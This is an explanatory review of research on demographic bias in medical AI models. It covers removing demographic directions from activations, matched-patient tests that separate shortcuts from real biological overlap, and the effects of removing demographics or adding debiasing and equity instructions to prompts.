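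Removing a whole direction in a model's activations may work better than changing a few units. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, had models recommend films after conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age. Hints that the user was Black shifted the recommendations of all five models. The more a hint changed the activations, the more the recommendations shifted. In three of the models, removing the direction associated with a hint could suppress its effect with little loss of general ability, but the researchers could not always remove one attribute's influence without affecting another's.

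### Shortcut or real biology?

Removing demographic information from a model can also remove biological information that medical answers need, which is not a concern for film recommendations. Suppose researchers remove the direction that represents age in a model's internal activity, and the model's diagnoses get worse. The model may have been using age as a shortcut, or the disease may resemble ageing, so that removing the signs of age also removed signs of the disease. Accuracy would fall in both cases, so the drop alone can't show which explanation is right.

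A direction in a model's activations that encodes one property can overlap with information the model needs for other purposes. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a model usually got right but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe could partly detect these failures from the activations. Removing the direction the probe relied on lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions hardly changed it. The direction for failure overlapped heavily with activations that the model needed to answer correctly. Liu's study didn't involve demographics, but a direction for sex or race could overlap with medical information in the same way.

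Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, developed a test that can separate the two explanations, though for medical images rather than text. Six models converted retinal photographs or chest X-rays into lists of numbers, and Sharma trained simple classifiers to detect disease from those numbers. One disease was glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve and is more common in older people. Both glaucoma and ageing change the appearance of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

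Removing the directions for age and sex lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and disease. In one glaucoma dataset, the loss was between 3.2 and 9.0 points, depending on the model. (Accuracy here is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random healthy one.)

Sharma then paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and within two years of the same age. In these pairs, age and sex no longer predict who is ill, so a classifier can't gain anything by using them as a shortcut. If removing their directions still lowers accuracy, the images must contain signs of disease that overlap with signs of age or sex. Removing any two directions can do some harm, so Sharma subtracted the average loss from directions based on randomly reassigned ages and sexes:

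excess loss = loss in matched patients − average loss with shuffled ages and sexes

After matching, no excess loss was larger than 0.5 points, the smallest loss the test can reliably detect. Sharma concludes that the original losses came from demographic shortcuts. In four of the 12 combinations, matching on age alone would have led to a different conclusion, because a small loss remained until Sharma also matched on sex. The glaucoma dataset with the largest losses had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex.

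Sharma also ran the test on data with a known answer. Adding an artificial overlap to the X-ray data produced an excess loss of 1.0 or 2.4 points, depending on the size of the overlap, so the test can detect overlap. But it can also miss some, as it did in the retinal data, where a large artificial overlap produced an excess loss of only 0.7 points because the classifier recovered most of the missing information from other numbers.

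Sharma's study defines "shortcut" more broadly than the definition used so far, as any use of age or sex that depends on their association with the disease, including a sound base rate. Glaucoma is more common in older people, so a classifier that gives some weight to age is not necessarily wrong. But the dataset with the largest losses exaggerated this link, because its healthy patients were younger than those with glaucoma. The ten healthy eyes with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people who were on average 15 years older than those with the lowest scores, although an eye doctor's estimates of the visible sign of glaucoma were similar in both groups.

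The study also supports the distinction between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses. In the same dataset, a probe explained 65% of the variation in age using one model's internal activity and 34% using another's, yet removing age and sex harmed the second model more.

A similar test could work for language models. Researchers could match hospital notes from patients with and without lupus by age, sex and race, then check whether removing the direction that represents sex in the model's activations still makes its diagnoses less accurate. They would need many notes, because most lupus patients are women and few patients without lupus would match on all three.

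### Incomplete interventions and closed models

When an intervention has no effect, the model may not be using the attribute, or the researchers may have removed only part of the signal. Sharma applied a standard removal method and found that simple probes could no longer detect age, but in one case a small neural network could detect it almost as well as before. Any later stage of a model that is at least as flexible as that network could still use the information about age.

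A researcher who looks for a race feature only at the token where a model chooses its answer could miss one that had already influenced that answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave three open models cases that ranged from minor complaints to emergencies and asked for a one-letter answer. Features for medical topics were active while the models processed the case but inactive at the token where they chose the letter.

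Finding a signal is also much easier than correcting an error with it. Basu and colleagues tried four methods on the hazards their models had missed. Increasing 20 features linked to hazards corrected none of Qwen's 79 missed cases. The most successful method corrected 19 of the 79 but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had detected.

The language models in these studies are small, with 2 to 20 billion parameters, and larger models may not represent race and sex in the same way. Researchers chose them because patching and steering require access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and these models' weights are public. Most commercial developers keep their weights private, so outside researchers can test their models only by changing the input text and comparing the answers. The developers could run the internal tests themselves or give independent auditors access.

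## What happens when demographics are removed or the model is told to ignore them?

A hospital that can't inspect a commercial model's activations can still leave the patient's demographics out of the prompt or tell the model to ignore them. People usually suggest these steps to make a model fairer, but they also test whether demographics affect its answers. If the answers change, researchers also need to know whether they became more or less accurate to find out whether using the demographics was justified.

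### What a loss of accuracy means

If a model predicts real outcomes less accurately without an attribute, the attribute carried information. That information may reflect a real difference in disease rates or unequal care. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people in each of two groups, but doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in one group and only 50% in the other, whose members see doctors less often. Medical records will then show rates of 8% and 5%. Knowing the patient's group helps a model predict the records, although both groups are equally likely to be ill. Researchers can avoid this problem by using an outcome that doesn't depend on access to a doctor, such as the results of a study that tests everyone.

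If accuracy stays the same when a demographic attribute is removed, the model may not have needed the attribute, or it may have inferred it from other details, as Adam and colleagues' programs did with redacted notes.

The result can also differ between hospitals. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) tested a model that predicts complications from cancer patients' laboratory results. On patients from the same source as its training data, the model ranked a patient who developed a complication above one who didn't about 74% of the time, with or without age and sex. On two outside datasets, where accuracy was 64.2% and 61.6%, removing both attributes lowered it by 2.3 and 1.9 points. The laboratory results seem to have made age and sex redundant only for patients from the training source. But the differences are small, and some may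 be noise, since removing sex alone lowered accuracy more than removing both on one outside dataset.

### Predicting diabetes with and without demographics

*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could read patients' notes and predict who would soon be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The notes came from a private collection at one US hospital and from public records in Boston. Including patients' demographics slightly improved the language models' accuracy, though the paper doesn't give the size of the improvement. It reduced the accuracy of two other systems, which combined information from more visits.

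The effect on group differences varied between the two hospitals. These are the gaps between Black patients and all other patients in the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| Hospital and measure | With demographics | Without demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Private: share predicted to get diabetes | +9 | +1 |
| Private: share of future cases detected | +13 | +3 |
| Boston: share predicted to get diabetes | +4 | −12 |
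| Boston: share of future cases detected | −3 | −23 |

Removing the demographics nearly closed the gaps at the private hospital but made the model miss many more future cases among Black patients in Boston. Without the demographic label, a gap can arise only from differences in the notes or from chance. In Boston, the label may have partly offset a disadvantage that came from the notes. The Boston test had only 291 patients, so its results are imprecise.

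The researchers matched test patients with and without diabetes on age, sex and race, which left these attributes with almost no predictive value by themselves. Before matching, the attributes alone could rank a patient who would get diabetes above one who wouldn't 73% of the time at the private hospital and 64% of the time in Boston. If the slight gain in accuracy occurred in the matched patients, it can't have come from base rates. The models may have interpreted a finding better because they knew the patient's age, or the gain may be due to chance.

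Matching also means that diabetes was about equally common in each racial group in the test, so a difference in base rates can't justify the 9-point gap at the private hospital. Among the hospital's ordinary patients, where race was associated with diabetes, the same tendency might have made the predictions more accurate.

Chaturvedi and colleagues urge caution because the language models may rely on "unstable demographic shortcuts", and the contrast between the two hospitals supports this. A later revision of the paper added a more direct test that gives the model one demographic attribute and no medical evidence, so any difference in predicted risk must come from that attribute. But like Vohra's questions about a missing image, this test measures the model's starting estimate, not how much the attribute affects predictions when the model also has a full set of notes. Some difference would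 be correct, because diabetes is more common in older people.

Doctors use demographics for this task too. In one case, a system the team built from two Llama models rated a patient's risk as low because his blood sugar was normal and his only risk factor was obesity. He later got diabetes. An endocrinologist who reviewed the case thought the system should have given more weight to his severe obesity and Hispanic ethnicity. Withholding his ethnicity would have removed one of the two facts the doctor considered most important.

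Auditors who can see only a model's scores can compare its accuracy on all patients with its accuracy on matched ones, as Sharma proposes. A large drop after matching on age means much of the accuracy came from age differences between patients. Accuracy alone can hide this reliance on age. In one glaucoma dataset, further training left a model's accuracy unchanged but nearly doubled how closely its scores for healthy eyes followed the patient's age.

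### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant facts

A prompt can leave the demographics in the text and tell the model not to use them. *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025) tested this on two invented epilepsy cases. In the diagnostic case, a 32-year-old has collapsed three times with shaking, loss of consciousness and incontinence, and has normal brain scans and recordings. The correct diagnosis was epilepsy. One version describes a male banker from Texas, and the other an undocumented woman from Mexico with dirty clothes and a bad smell. In the treatment case, a patient has had a seizure despite taking medication, and the correct answer was to adjust the medication. One version describes a wealthy man and the other a poor woman.

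Six models answered each version ten times, with and without an added sentence, for a total of 480 answers. The sentence asked the model to consider what would happen if the irrelevant facts were different, and to answer as if they had been removed. The gap in this table is the accuracy for the wealthy man minus the accuracy for the poor woman, in percentage points:

| Model | Diagnosis: gap | Diagnosis: accuracy | Treatment: gap | Treatment: accuracy |
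|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 → 0 | 35% → 100% | 70 → −10 | 35% → 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 → 0 | 65% → 100% | 30 → 0 | 85% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 → 100 | 65% → 50% | 80 → 10 | 60% → 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 → 20 | 0% → 10% | 0 → 0 | 100% → 100% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 → −10 | 30% → 15% | −20 → 30 | 20% → 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40 → 50 | 20% → 55% | −10 → 20 | 5% → 10% |
| All six | 45 → 27 | 36% → 55% | 25 → 8 | 51% → 63% |

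Gemini 3 Pro never diagnosed epilepsy in the woman without the instruction and always did with it. This is strong evidence that her description had prevented the correct answer in this case. But the averages combine very different results. In the diagnostic case, the gap shrank for three models and grew for the other three.

A smaller gap wasn't always an improvement. Grok's diagnostic gap shrank mainly because its accuracy in recognising the banker's epilepsy fell from 60% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 had no diagnostic gap at first because it was wrong every time for both patients. An audit that reported only the gaps would have rated Opus best before the instruction and counted Grok as a success after it.

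The study used only one case per task, so it can't show how well the instruction works in general. Ten repeats are also few, so chance could easily have produced the fall in Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy for the woman from three in ten to zero. The two descriptions differ in sex, origin, job and appearance, so it is unclear which the models responded to. Sex may also be clinically relevant here, because doctors more often diagnose seizures with a psychological cause in women, and normal test results don't rule out that diagnosis. The study had no neutral instruction for comparison, such as a request to think again, which might have helped just as much.

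The added sentence doesn't specify which facts are irrelevant. In their study of internal features, Ahsan and Wallace used a more specific instruction: "Do not make hidden assumptions about the patient based on their race." This is less likely to be misunderstood, but it gives the model no guidance on when race is a useful clue. Huang and colleagues also tried having models rewrite stigmatizing notes in neutral language before answering.

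A larger study tested whether general reasoning prompts reduce bias. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 published cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. They found ten significant differences between groups with a basic prompt, four with a prompt to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and none with a prompt to think step by step. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts.

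The researchers conclude that step-by-step prompting may reduce bias, but they chose not to correct for multiple tests. They made 216 comparisons by race and, by my count of their design, 72 by sex.

The study found 14 significant results in 288 comparisons, about as many as would occur by chance if there were no real effects. The tests overlap, so chance results can also cluster under one prompt. The study is therefore weak evidence both that the models were biased and that step-by-step prompting helped.

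### When an equity instruction adds demographics

Some instructions ask the model to consider fairness between demographic groups instead of ignoring demographics. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* measured a side effect of such instructions. It tested 47 models on 500 questions from each of four medical question sets under four conditions, for a total of 376,000 answers. One condition added nothing to the prompt, and the other three added a sentence about equity, a sentence about careful medical reasoning, or a nonsense sentence.

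Without an added sentence, the models mentioned demographics that the question hadn't stated in 0.7% of answers. Adding the equity sentence raised the rate in every model, to 33.1% overall. With the nonsense sentence, the rate stayed at 0.7%. In the typical model, the rate was 18 times as high with the equity sentence as with the sentence about careful reasoning. The content of the equity sentence must therefore have caused most of the increase. The rate also depended on how the equity sentence was worded, ranging from 14% to 56% across versions. The four leading commercial models averaged 49%, compared with 19% for the specialised medical models, perhaps because the commercial models follow instructions more closely.

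The patient in the thyroid case mentioned earlier was a 40-year-old woman with a painless, growing swelling in her neck, symptoms of an overactive thyroid and a normal blood test for inflammation. The question did not give her race. When the prompt included the equity sentence, an instruction to account for disparities affecting minorities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women" and then chose the wrong diagnosis. It diagnosed her correctly in the other three conditions.

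About 91% of the additions were general statements about populations, not claims about the patient. Language models classified 2.4% of all answers under the equity sentence as changed by the added demographics, nearly always in favour of a wrong option. Yet overall accuracy fell by 0.8 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%. Either some of those answers would have been wrong anyway, or the equity sentence improved other answers. The study reports no instability floor, so random variation may account for some of the 2.4%.

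### A multi-step workflow

Developers can also build a workflow around the model. *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2025) compared five models and built a workflow around DeepSeek V3, which had shown the smallest racial differences in diagnosis. One step searches the web and drafts a list of diagnoses. The next retrieves similar cases from a store of real cases with experts' diagnosis lists, then writes the final list, weighting the store at 90% and the draft at 10%.

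Xing and Gouliev tested it on ten emergency cases, each with four racial labels and ten runs per label. The average difference between racial groups in the ranking of the main diagnoses fell from 0.26 to 0.16. The share of comparisons with a significant difference rose from zero to one in 60 (1.7%). The average p-value rose from 0.79 to 0.82, which they count as an improvement. But a p-value also depends on how much the answers vary and how many there are, so a higher one doesn't necessarily mean less bias.

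A workflow that copied the same stored list for every patient with a given complaint would show no racial difference. With a 90% weight on the store, this workflow may have come close to doing that. Xing and Gouliev don't say whether the store excluded the ten test cases. If it included them, the workflow could look up the experts' answers, which it couldn't do for a new patient. Xing and Gouliev also didn't measure whether accuracy differed by race.

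Instructions alone had little effect in their other test, in which the five models invented patients for each of ten diseases. The prompt included instructions to follow the real racial distribution of each disease and avoid stereotypes, but every model still departed significantly from that distribution for every disease.

### Restored attention or suppressed differences?

If an instruction makes the answers for two groups more alike, the model may be giving more weight to the medical findings, or it may have stopped using group differences that matter. A test can distinguish these explanations by scoring both cases where the groups should get the same answer and cases where they should get different ones. The difference awareness benchmarks by Wang and colleagues do this outside medicine. They showed that debiasing prompts did harm, including one that stated it was illegal to consider any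 protected characteristic.

A medical version could use lupus cases with and without conclusive test results. These invented results show why both kinds of case are necessary:

| Correct answers out of 100 | No instruction | Instruction restores weight to the findings | Instruction suppresses differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups should get the same answer | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| Groups should get different answers | 80 | 85 | 55 |

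The two instructions would score the same on a test that included only the cases in the top row. As in a crossed design, the researchers should also change a decisive finding and check that the answer changes to match.

The same test would show whether a better instruction exists. Zhang and colleagues' two-step method, which starts by asking whether a difference is relevant, nearly always improved difference awareness more than asking a model to review its answer for bias. Only cases that call for equal treatment can show whether the method also adds unwarranted distinctions.

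None of the medical studies that tested instructions separately scored cases where demographics should affect the answer and cases where they should not. Horiuchi and colleagues excluded 44 of their original 330 cases because the diseases were much more common in one sex. That was sensible for a test of unjustified differences, but including those cases could have shown whether step-by-step prompting also made the models ignore a patient's sex when it mattered.
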